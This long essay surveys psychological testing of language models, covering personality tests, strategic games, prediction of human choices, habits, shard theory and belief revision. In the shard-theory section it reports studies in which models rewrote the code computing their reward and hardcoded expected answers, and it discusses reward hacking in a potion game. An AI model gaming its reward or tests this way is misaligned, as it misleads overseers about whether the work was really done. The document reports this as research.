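Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from people's answers to a questionnaire, assuming that the trait exists and causes those answers. When they use the questionnaire with a new population, such as people in another country, they check that it still measures the same thing, a property called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers need to do the same check when they give language models a questionnaire designed for people.

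One way to check is factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. In the human sample, questions about the same trait mostly grouped together. In the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the groups were largely arbitrary. One group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreement counts against the trait, such as "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery". This suggests the answers depended more on which way a statement was worded than on what it was about.

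The result comes from old models, and Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that treating 400 runs of one model as 400 people is a weakness. If a model is more like a single person, the runs are like one person taking the test 400 times, and most of the variation between them is noise. Even an excellent questionnaire would then show no sensible groups, because the groups come from stable differences between people. On the persona view, an assistant is roughly one character, so we should expect this result. Peereboom and colleagues reply that honesty and sadism should still have moved in opposite directions, but one person's day-to-day fluctuations needn't follow the pattern found across a population. A better test would use many different characters or many different models.

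A language model can answer a psychological test consistently even if its score doesn't reflect how it behaves. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found moderate reliability when they varied the questions and prompts. To find out whether a low sexism score means anything, someone has to check whether the model also treats men and women alike in tasks such as ranking job applications. This check matters especially for assistants, because developers train them to sound fair-minded, and a model could learn to describe itself as fair without acting fairly.

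A model's training text may also include the test and discussions of how to score it. Peereboom and colleagues could rule this out for GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, because the dark-traits questionnaire came out in December 2021 and those models' training data ended that September.

Finally, the format of a test shouldn't drive the answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play rock-paper-scissors using the letters J, Q and Z instead of the usual words, because models have biases about those words. People have such biases too, but a researcher comparing the two groups has to rule them out as the cause of any difference.

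### Altered stories and strategic games

A good way to test whether a model's answer depends on familiar wording is to change the meaning while keeping almost all of the wording. Suppose the cupboards in the puzzle about Maxi's chocolate have glass doors. The rest of the story stays the same, but Maxi can now see that the chocolate is in the green cupboard. A model that still says he will look in the blue one is probably completing a well-known puzzle rather than keeping track of what Maxi knows.

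Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that language models failed on trivial alterations of this sort. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is more useful for designing tests than for judging what current models can do. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. This happened even with Centaur, which researchers had trained specifically on human responses in psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against people again for every new use.

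Sohail and colleagues used games instead of stories, since a player can't win by recognising a familiar plot. In the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. The employer, an algorithm that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players, with an average payoff of 26.6. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but reached 27.8 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. At rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average.

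The researchers conclude that the models show signs of working out what the opponent is thinking, but the results for two models are reason for some caution. The instruction to predict the employer's move also raised DeepSeek's payoff from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. These gains can't have come from knowing what the employer would do, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so the instruction may mainly have made these two models less repetitive and therefore harder to exploit.

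### Can models predict what people will do?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict what human participants did, whereas the tests so far used the model as the participant. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, written out as text. In one experiment, people pressed E if a compound was an English word and R if it was not. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but also mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane". To predict people well, a model has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

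The researchers scored each prediction with the same penalty as in pre-training, the negative log-likelihood −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better. The best model, the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% per response.

They then compared base models with their post-trained versions using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

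d = (average score after post-training − average score before) / standard deviation

Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average d across experiments was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to process images as well.

These effects are small by the usual convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model had about a 53% chance of being worse than a random score from the base model, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The consistency and the trend are striking, though. In successive generations of instruction-following Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 (Qwen2) to 0.04 (Qwen2.5), 0.13 (Qwen3) and 0.16 (Qwen3.5), while the base models kept getting better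 at predicting people.

Overconfidence can't fully explain why post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices. Suppose that people choose option A over option B 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39, because it is penalised heavily whenever someone picks B. Both models' top guess is A, so they are right equally often. Binz and colleagues found that post-training also made models' top guesses less accurate, which overconfidence alone would not do.

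The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. The researchers suggest that people rely on shortcuts when they reason, that base models learn these shortcuts from human text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. If so, a post-trained model is worse at predicting "R" for "seaplane" because it was trained to answer such questions correctly.

Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interviews made almost no difference (d between −0.02 and 0.02), perhaps because the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices, which probably predict the next choice better than nationality does. But the result was the same in experiments on development,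 where age is known to matter.

Post-training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting human responses. Centaur is itself a post-trained model, fine-tuned on the human responses in a smaller predecessor of Psych-201, and its predictions improved by a d of 0.28 on experiments it had not seen. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. The effect of post-training therefore depends on what developers train a model to do. Most of them are trying to make an assistant that gives correct answers, which people often don't give.

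### Letting the models make their own choices

Such predictions are limited because, at every step of a Psych-201 transcript, the model sees what the person actually did up to that point, even if the model would have done something else. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* that this hides errors that build up. If the model makes an odd choice, that choice has no effect on the later steps.

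Cao and colleagues therefore built MindGym, a set of 25 psychological tasks in which a model's own choices determine what happens next. Those choices may lead to situations no human has ever been in, so the researchers trained a small neural network on human data for each task and used it to estimate how likely a person would be to act as the model did. Models that could consult a record of earlier rounds scored much closer to people than models that could not. For the two models where the researchers could measure it, though, most of the gain came from choices becoming more predictable.

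A high score for human-likeness can be misleading. In the N-back task, participants say whether the current item matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier, and usually it doesn't. A program that always answers "no match" performs at chance level, but its average log-likelihood was −0.249, better than the −0.458 of real people, because "no match" is the most common human answer. In another task, GPT-5.6 Luna scored above the human benchmark, but it chose the same first door as on the previous round 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the network trained on human data.

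Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found similar repetition when models could choose their own goals. Their game has six potions with unknown recipes, some needing two ingredients and some four. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion and tries to brew it. After the last round, the player takes a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 human players succeeded in brewing their chosen potion 40% of the time, and tended to cycle through the different potions. They got 64% right in the test on those potions.

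GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores fell in the test because they had mostly kept making easy potions they already knew how to make. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, which means exploiting a known way to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, since nobody had told the models that there would be a test, and if the aim is to brew potions successfully, there is no reason to stop brewing one that works. The people's behaviour needs explaining more than the models' does, because nobody paid them to learn the other recipes. Curiosity is the natural explanation, and the models showed much less sign of it.

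Some of the differences between the models and people had nothing to do with goals. Most of the five models picked the first potion on the list more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly at the game but much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the rules the same, so its low score doesn't measure only how it chooses goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as they did, although its runs varied less from one another than theirs did. Asking models to act like the human participants helped little, and Centaur also differed from people, despite its training.

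### Average judgments

In the broadest comparison so far, *COGGYM* (September 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 258 experiments from 100 papers and ran them on 50 models. Most of the experiments concern common sense, such as judging how much blame each person deserves when several people contributed to an accident. They compared each model's average answer with the human participants' average answer using R², the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

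| Type of experiment | Best model | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures come from splitting the participants in half and correcting for the smaller samples. The best models thus capture much of how people judge, but they are much further from the average person than one group of people is from another. Larger models did better. Over the same two years, models improved much faster on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

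Wu and colleagues do not think the models differ from people because they reason better. Most of the experiments have no correct answer, but in the 11 that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. Gemini's judgments were also most human-like where it did best relative to people. Although 11 experiments is a small sample, these results give no support to the idea that superior reasoning explains the difference between the models and people.

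The researchers also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the originals with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini, so unreliable human data can't explain the whole difference either. Copying from training text doesn't seem to have inflated the results much. Gemini could name the paper in 29 of 175 cases when shown an experiment's materials, but better recall of the title was not significantly associated with a closer match to the human answers.

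### Can an assistant be human-like and still unlike people?

Marks and colleagues explain assistants as human-like characters, while Binz and colleagues find that the training that produces assistants makes models less human-like. These claims are compatible because they are about different things. The persona selection model concerns the Assistant's traits and how training on one behaviour spreads to others, while Psych-201 measures how well a network predicts the individual choices of ordinary research participants. Sherlock Holmes, for example, is a recognisably human character, but his answers to a reasoning test would be a poor guide to most people's answers.

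However, Binz and colleagues left out the chat formatting that normally introduces the Assistant in their main comparison, so the models only had to continue a transcript about someone else. The post-trained models still did worse, and they did even worse with the formatting. The coin-flip experiments offer a possible explanation. The Assistant's preferences affected the user's text in those experiments, and its competence may similarly affect the key presses a model predicts for a research participant. If so, when a post-trained model predicts a person's choice wrongly, its error should tend toward the key the Assistant would have pressed. Anyone with the Psych-201 transcripts could check this.

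The two claims would conflict if training could change the Assistant's character without changing its choices. According to the persona selection model, an Assistant trained to be impatient in conversation will also, when answering for itself, more often prefer $50 today to $80 next month, as impatient people do. If researchers tried this with many traits and the choices didn't change, or changed at random, "character" would be the wrong word for what the training had changed. The little evidence available suggests that choices do change with character. In *Story Imprinting*, stories about an adviser who disliked spreadsheets made the Assistant choose spreadsheet tasks less often.

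### Do human comparisons narrow research?

A more general objection is that researchers use human comparisons too readily. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common anthropomorphic language is in about 200,000 research abstracts. (An earlier version, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), gives the count as over 250,000.) They hid the words for a system, such as "the model", and had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if "he" or "she" fit better in at least one sentence.

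In a large archive of language-processing research, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Among newer papers about large language models, the share rose from over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024, according to the text. But the accompanying graph's vertical axis stops at 30%, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

Ibrahim and Cheng's real target is the assumptions behind the words. They discuss five:

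- human-like methods are the best way for a model to do a task;
- a safe model has to reason about human values;
- tests made for people are the right tests for models;
- human-like behaviour deserves human labels, such as "deception";
- using a model should be like talking to a person.

They argue that each assumption can make researchers overlook alternatives. A developer who thinks of a model's flattery as a character flaw may try to fix it by telling the model to be more independent, when changing the training data might work better. A researcher who assumes that reasoning must take place in words may overlook that a model could pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into text.

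Splitting text into pieces of words is a less convincing example of a human-like approach, because the usual algorithms choose those pieces by how often they occur, a method that comes more from data compression than from any theory of the mind. Reasoning without words would have a drawback, since people could no longer read the steps.

Ibrahim and Cheng themselves acknowledge that human comparisons have produced some of the field's most useful techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, and that some human framing may be unavoidable for systems that learn from human text and talk to people. They want researchers to use both approaches that draw on human comparisons and approaches that don't. Researchers can also borrow a psychologist's experiment without assuming that the model is like a person. For example, Molinaro and colleagues used a game designed for people and found that language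 models preferred the first item on a list, a preference the human participants did not have.

Their objection is strongest against relying on human tests alone. Psychologists designed those tests around the ways people differ and make mistakes, but language models also have weaknesses of their own. For instance, they do worse on tasks and examples that are improbable given their training text, and Ibrahim and Cheng cite evidence that this persists even in models trained to reason. Human tests weren't designed to detect this, so researchers have to start from how the model was trained and work out where it is likely to fail.

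## Do trained systems form habits?

In the potion game, GPT-5 kept brewing easy potions that it already knew how to make. That repetition might count as a habit in the everyday sense, but psychologists define a habit more narrowly, as an action that a cue triggers because the action was rewarded in that situation before, regardless of what the outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action is one that a person or animal chooses for the outcome they expect. Opening the fridge to get milk is goal-directed, but someone who opens it every time they walk past, even when it is unplugged and empty, has a habit.

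Habits and goal-directed actions look identical as long as the outcome is worth having. To tell them apart, psychologists use outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson applied to rats in 1981. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food undesirable, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. When the rat returns to the lever, it stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but keeps pressing if it has formed a habit. The lever delivers nothing during this test, because a rat that received the devalued food could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and then even a habit would fade.

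By this standard, nobody knows whether GPT-5 had a habit, because the researchers never made its easy potions worthless.

### Stored values and planning

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed what is still the usual account of the difference between the two rats. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines anticipate the future, in their account the goal-directed system plans using a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, while the habitual system only stores values learned from past rewards.

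A stored value can be a single number, Q, for how well pressing the lever has paid off. After each press, the learner moves Q a fifth of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

Q ← Q + 0.2(r − Q)

If Q starts at 0 and every press earns a reward of 1, Q rises to 0.2, then 0.36, and reaches about 0.99 after 20 presses. Now the experimenters make the food worthless and test without feedback. No new r arrives, so Q stays at 0.99 and the learner keeps pressing. Nothing in the number records what the reward was. A planner instead multiplies the probability that pressing brings food by what the food is worth now, gets 1 × 0 = 0, and stops. (With feedback, Q would lose a fifth of its value at each press and fall to about 0.11 after ten.)

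The formula doesn't explain why rats form habits only after long training. After just five presses Q is 0.67, and a learner that had only Q would already keep pressing for worthless food. Daw and colleagues suggested that an animal has both systems and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate. Practice makes the stored value more certain, so the animal gradually comes to rely on it.

An animal could also pass the devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* points out that the animal might store a prediction of where each action eventually leads and multiply it by the destination's current value. To detect this, experimenters can change the route instead of the reward. Suppose pressing the lever opens a door to a room containing food. The experimenters put the rat straight into the room, where it finds that the food is gone, and then return it to the lever.

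| What the learner stores | Food becomes worthless | Food disappears from the room |
|---|---|---|
| A value for pressing | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| A prediction that pressing ends in food | Stops | Keeps pressing |
| A model of each step | Stops | Stops |

Only the last learner can combine "pressing leads to the room" with "the room is empty". So a machine that stops pressing for worthless food isn't acting from a simple habit, but it may not be planning either.

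### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how rewards could produce something richer than lever-pressing. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that form through rewarding events and become active in particular contexts.

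Pope and Turner's main example is a baby drinking juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that led to it, such as "if a juice pouch is in view, reach for it". Later rewards strengthen turning round to look for a pouch, and then working out where one might be. The child ends up with a juice shard, a cluster of computations that steers behaviour towards juice when something brings juice to mind. A friend's smile could build a friendship shard in the same way, by strengthening the thoughts that led to telling a joke.

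David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* describes the simplest shards as little more than fixed responses to a cue, while the largest can plan and take account of one another. The simplest shard is close to what psychologists call a habit, and a large one should behave more like a goal. If the theory is right, the baby who only reaches for pouches it can see should fail a devaluation test that the older child passes.

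Turner drew a further conclusion, that "reward is not the optimization target". By this he means that training a system with rewards doesn't generally produce a system that wants reward. The reason is easiest to see in the simplest policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network's tendency to take each action:

change in weights = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The reward r only scales the step. The network doesn't have to represent r, or even receive it as an input. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the computations running at the time are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations.

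By Turner's criterion, a system that pursues reward would reliably choose the reward without the completed task over the completed task without the reward. This resembles devaluation, because it separates an outcome from the reward that usually comes with it. People often don't choose the reward in such cases. Udell's overview gives the example of heroin, which most people know to be intensely rewarding but avoid because they expect a craving for it to crowd out the things they care about now.

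*When is reward ever the optimization target* records the critic gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This seems right for a program that learns to predict reward and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner restricted the original argument to methods without that kind of planning, although many readers took it as a claim about all reinforcement learning.

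Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, that a system can't come to seek reward early in training because it hasn't yet learned what reward is. Language models learn a great deal about reward in pre-training, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. The evidence so far mostly supports Turner's view. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks in which they could earn the reward without doing the work, then gave them access to a mock-up of the code that computed it. By Turner's count, the models rewrote that code in 8 of about 33,000 trials. But a model can also choose its actions for the sake of reward without changing the code, and researchers don't yet have a reliable test for that. Models much more often cheat by finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. Turner argues that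 this is different from seeking reward, since a model can cheat this way without aiming for the reward signal.

On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Pope said that a very capable AI made of shards would act on various desires set off by different situations, rather than pursue one goal.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The best-known experiments on shard theory used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

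Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the two. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances did better, at 82.4%. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when:

- the cheese was near the top-right corner;
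- the walk from the fork to the cheese was short;
- the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line.

The effect of straight-line distance is the most interesting, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If training had produced an agent that maximised reward, with later rewards counting for less, only the number of steps should have mattered. Turner had expected straight-line distance to matter too, reasoning that cheese that looks close should activate the cheese shard more strongly. The team reported the effect in an earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

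However, the post also reported that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was further from the corner. This was the opposite of what shard theory suggested, since such forks were less like the situations in which the mouse had earned rewards. In a stricter analysis, Peli Grietzer, one of the team, found that this effect was a statistical artefact. Grietzer also found strong evidence for the effects of walking distance and of the cheese's distance from the corner, but only weak evidence for the effect of straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues later found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions. But an image-processing network combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture, so closeness on the screen might matter for reasons that have little to do with past rewards.

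The researchers then examined 128 grids of numbers about halfway through the network, 11 of which seemed to track the position of the cheese. To check, they replaced the network's numbers in those 11 grids with the numbers it produced for another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well far from the route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also track it in ways that the researchers did not find.

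This evidence about mechanism shows that the network has a component for seeking cheese that researchers can redirect. It is weaker evidence for shard theory over its competitors. The cheese and the corner always appeared together in training, so any theory on which networks learn whatever accompanies reward would predict some attraction to both.

Going to the corner isn't a habit in the simplest sense either. The mazes were new, so no fixed sequence of moves would have got the mouse there. The usual devaluation test wouldn't reveal much about this network, because it has no memory and its weights no longer change. Making the cheese worthless would not change the network's input, so it would behave exactly as before. A fair test would need a network that could learn what the cheese was currently worth, perhaps from a number on the screen that varied during training.

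### Objections from human learning

Critics of shard theory argue that it leaves out much of how people learn. A child learns through reward to reach for juice, but an adult on a diet can notice the urge and pour water instead. People also pick up many long-term aims by imitation or from what others tell them, without being rewarded for the specific behaviour. A commenter on *shard theory is it true for humans* concluded that the theory is right about very basic reinforcement learners, but wondered whether larger systems might develop higher-level goals of their own.

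Shard theorists reply that a wish to be healthy is itself a shard, and that it can steer a person away from the sweet shop before the craving for sweets starts. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a shard can be anything from a reflex to a lifelong plan, shards can explain both giving in to the craving and resisting it. The theory needs to predict which shard will control behavior in a given situation, as Turner tried to do for the mouse.

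Genetics raises a different difficulty for Pope and Turner, who assume that the brain's cortex starts out mostly unstructured and that experience builds values out of a few crude inborn rewards. In a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, Polderman and colleagues found that, on average, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. For political values, the share is around 40%. Growing up in the same family typically makes people only a little more alike, which is surprising if values come from a history of rewards, since siblings share much of that history.

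Turner answers that genes can influence values without encoding them. Mathematical ability is heritable, although no gene encodes algebra. Genes might affect how quickly parts of the brain learn, or how rewarding a person finds sugar or company, so similar experiences would lead to different values. This would explain why values are heritable, but it doesn't obviously explain why family environment matters so little.

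Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, agrees with part of the theory. He too had criticised the loose assumption that reinforcement learners plan to maximise future reward, and he thinks the cortex learns most of its content from scratch. But he gives inborn drives, including social ones, a much larger role than Pope and Turner do. These drives continue to produce rewards and punishments throughout life. If he is right, a value that parents rewarded in childhood may fade once only the adult's own drives can reinforce it, and family would then influence adult values less than a simple history of rewards suggests.

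### Habits are hard to produce in people

Researchers have repeatedly produced habits in rats by training them far longer than learning requires. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which researchers tried to do the same with healthy people and failed each time. If people worked like the simple Q-learner, experimenters could give anyone a habit in minutes.

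*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later moved the experiment from the laboratory to a phone game, and longer training did make players less sensitive to devaluation. However, the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, people who learned like the Q-learner also tended to be goal-directed rather than habitual. If that result holds up, stored values are a poor model of human habits, though they may still be a good model of habits in rats.

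*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a more recent design that produced inflexible responding in a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in the first experiment, and they haven't yet checked whether the result agrees with other tests or with people's habits in daily life.

Claire Gillan and colleagues found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking, learned which responses earned points as well as healthy participants did. When some outcomes stopped being worth points, the patients more often kept responding for them. As *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* describes, the patients also knew less about which response produced which outcome. Gillan and colleagues therefore thought the patients relied on habit because their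 goal-directed control was weak, rather than because their habits were too strong.

A simple trial-and-error program is therefore more habitual, in the strict sense, than most volunteers in a psychology laboratory. Calling a program's behaviour "habitual, as in people" may understate people's ability to notice that a reward has lost its value.

### Weights or context?

Language models can repeat an action for a reason that doesn't apply to rats or people. Suppose an AI agent has checked an empty inbox fifty times, and it reads a log of those checks before each step. A model trained to continue text may check again simply because another check is the most predictable next entry. This looks like a habit, but it doesn't meet psychologists' definition because it requires no reward.

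Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, use a new conversation, the remedy for the "tired" assistant, to test where a behaviour such as repeated checking is stored. If the agent keeps checking without the earlier log, the behaviour is either in the weights or in notes that the product has added to the new conversation. People can't be tested this way because they can't clear last week's repetitions from their memory.

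Several experiments with language models come close to testing for habits. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents managed simulated investments while researchers switched them between goals, such as high profits and low emissions. At the end, the agents had to state their goal. When switching alone had made an agent drift from its assigned goal, it almost always named a mixture of the two goals. This looks like an old routine persisting under a new goal, but the agents' weights hadn't changed, so whatever persisted was in the text they were reading.

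In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moved through small grid mazes. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door. In other mazes, a key lay on one of two equally short routes but had no use. The agent reached its goal less often in these mazes than in identical ones without a key. A person who picks up every key because keys were useful before has a habit. The researchers did not give this agent such a history, though, and it may have gone for the key because keys nearly always matter in the games that people write about.

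*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) draws on Edward Tolman's finding that rats learn their way around a maze before they find any food in it. A learner that stores only reward values couldn't do this. Language models that operated software through its screens also improved during a phase without rewards. Once rewards began, they improved further and ended slightly ahead of models that had received rewards throughout. The parallel with rats is loose, because a model can improve by practising the required format, without learning anything like a map. The 3-billion-weight model also gained more than the 7-billion-weight one, which got worse on some tests under both kinds of training.

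Engineers can also simply build habits in. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gave simulated characters a memory of cues and habitual actions, drawn from a list of 571 that they compiled from studies of people. For each possible action, a formula weighs the action's value for the current goal, Q, against the strength of the habit, H:

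U = w × Q + (1 − w) × H

The character takes the action with the highest U. Stress, tiredness and mental load lower w. Suppose a character has a habit of strength 0.9 that has become useless (Q = 0), and a sensible alternative with Q = 0.5 and no habit behind it. When the character is calm, with w = 0.7, the habit scores 0.27 and the alternative 0.35, so the character chooses the alternative. Under stress, with w = 0.35, the habit scores 0.59 and the alternative 0.18, so the character follows the habit. The character would therefore pass a devaluation test when calm and fail it under stress, much as people are thought to. But the programmers supplied the habits, so the system provides no evidence about whether training produces them.

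### An experiment waiting to be run

Schulz and Scheuber describe a devaluation experiment that could show whether a trained agent forms habits. Two identical copies of the agent learn from rewards to respond to certain cues in certain ways, but one trains briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters then devalue one of the outcomes, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the copies that it is now worthless. Finally, they test, without giving feedback, whether each copy still responds for that outcome.

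If it does, there are two rival explanations, the same two that researchers have proposed for compulsive behaviour in people. They predict different results:

| | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent ignore devaluation? | Only after long training | After brief and long training alike |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Yes | Poorly |
| Does it recover if researchers silence the pathway from cue to response? | Yes | No |

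The last row matters most for a language model. Its training text is full of descriptions of habits, so it might produce the pattern in the first two rows just by imitating those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber would check this by giving an untrained copy of the agent a written description of the agent's training history. Silencing a pathway avoids the problem because it changes the network while the text stays the same. It is also the hardest part to carry out, because the agent's habitual and goal-directed components must be separable, and nobody knows whether a language model has two such components.

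The choice of agent also matters because a program that stores only Q-values would fit the right-hand column perfectly but trivially, since it never had any goal-directed control to weaken. Its choices don't respond to devaluation after any amount of training, it has no representation of outcomes, and it has no planner to fall back on when its one pathway is silenced. Language models are better candidates, because even GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes in a text-based choice task.

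People may not fit either column neatly. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, argues that weak goal-directed control and habit aren't rival explanations, because weak control may allow habits to take over. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes patients who kept acting after their actions had stopped making much difference, although they could report the change. An agent that likewise had good knowledge but used it poorly after only brief training would match neither column.

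Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language-model agent yet. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Only three compared competing theories of a human condition, and those covered psychosis, depression and learned helplessness. The behavioural half of the experiment needs no new technique, and its result would help anyone whose agent keeps performing a step that no longer serves a purpose. If the agent ignores the change only after long training, stopping the training earlier should help. If it ignores the change from the beginning, less training won't help, and developers would do better to train it on what its actions lead to.

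## Do language models revise their beliefs as people do?

Beliefs are supposed to respond to new information, unlike habits, which persist even after their outcomes have become worthless. A person who learns that a shop has closed, for example, stops planning to go there. Language models also change their answers when given new information, and users readily describe this as a change of mind. Whether this description is accurate depends partly on what would count as a belief in a model.

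### What would count as a belief?

The simplest candidate for a model's belief is a stable answer, such as saying that Madrid is the capital of Spain however the question is worded. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, also ask that the model give reasons for the claim and draw inferences from it. Another candidate is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, which can rise or fall without the answer changing. The most demanding candidate is an internal representation that guides behaviour, so that changing it changes what the model says and does.

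A language model's credences are hard to measure because, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, a model can express uncertainty in two ways. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it could give a probability of 80% to the words "Cowboy Carter", or it could give nearly 100% to the sentence "I'm 80% sure it's Cowboy Carter". Post-training encourages models to express uncertainty in words, but nobody knows how completely they do so. A researcher who reads only the probabilities may therefore misjudge how uncertain a model is.

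It is also unclear whose beliefs they would be. If a network simulates many characters, as in the persona selection model, each character may have its own beliefs and the network none. Or a model may be more like an encyclopedia, which contains claims without believing them and whose editors are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues think that post-training weakens both comparisons, because it rewards truthful, consistent answers, but they don't know by how much. Most experiments on revision don't need to settle this, because researchers only have to measure an answer or a probability before and after the model receives new information.

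### Two standards of rational revision

Bayes' theorem describes how a credence should respond to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a neighbour's car was in the street last night. A witness says it was, and this witness is four times as likely to say so if the car was there as if it wasn't. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a credence of 0.8. The person then learns that the witness was abroad and would have told the same story either way. The testimony is now equally likely whether or not the car was there, so the credence should return to 0.5. It shouldn't fall lower, because worthless testimony isn't evidence against the claim either.

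If a second, independent and equally reliable witness had agreed, the odds would have reached 16:1, a credence of 0.94. Discrediting the first witness should then lower the credence only to 0.8.

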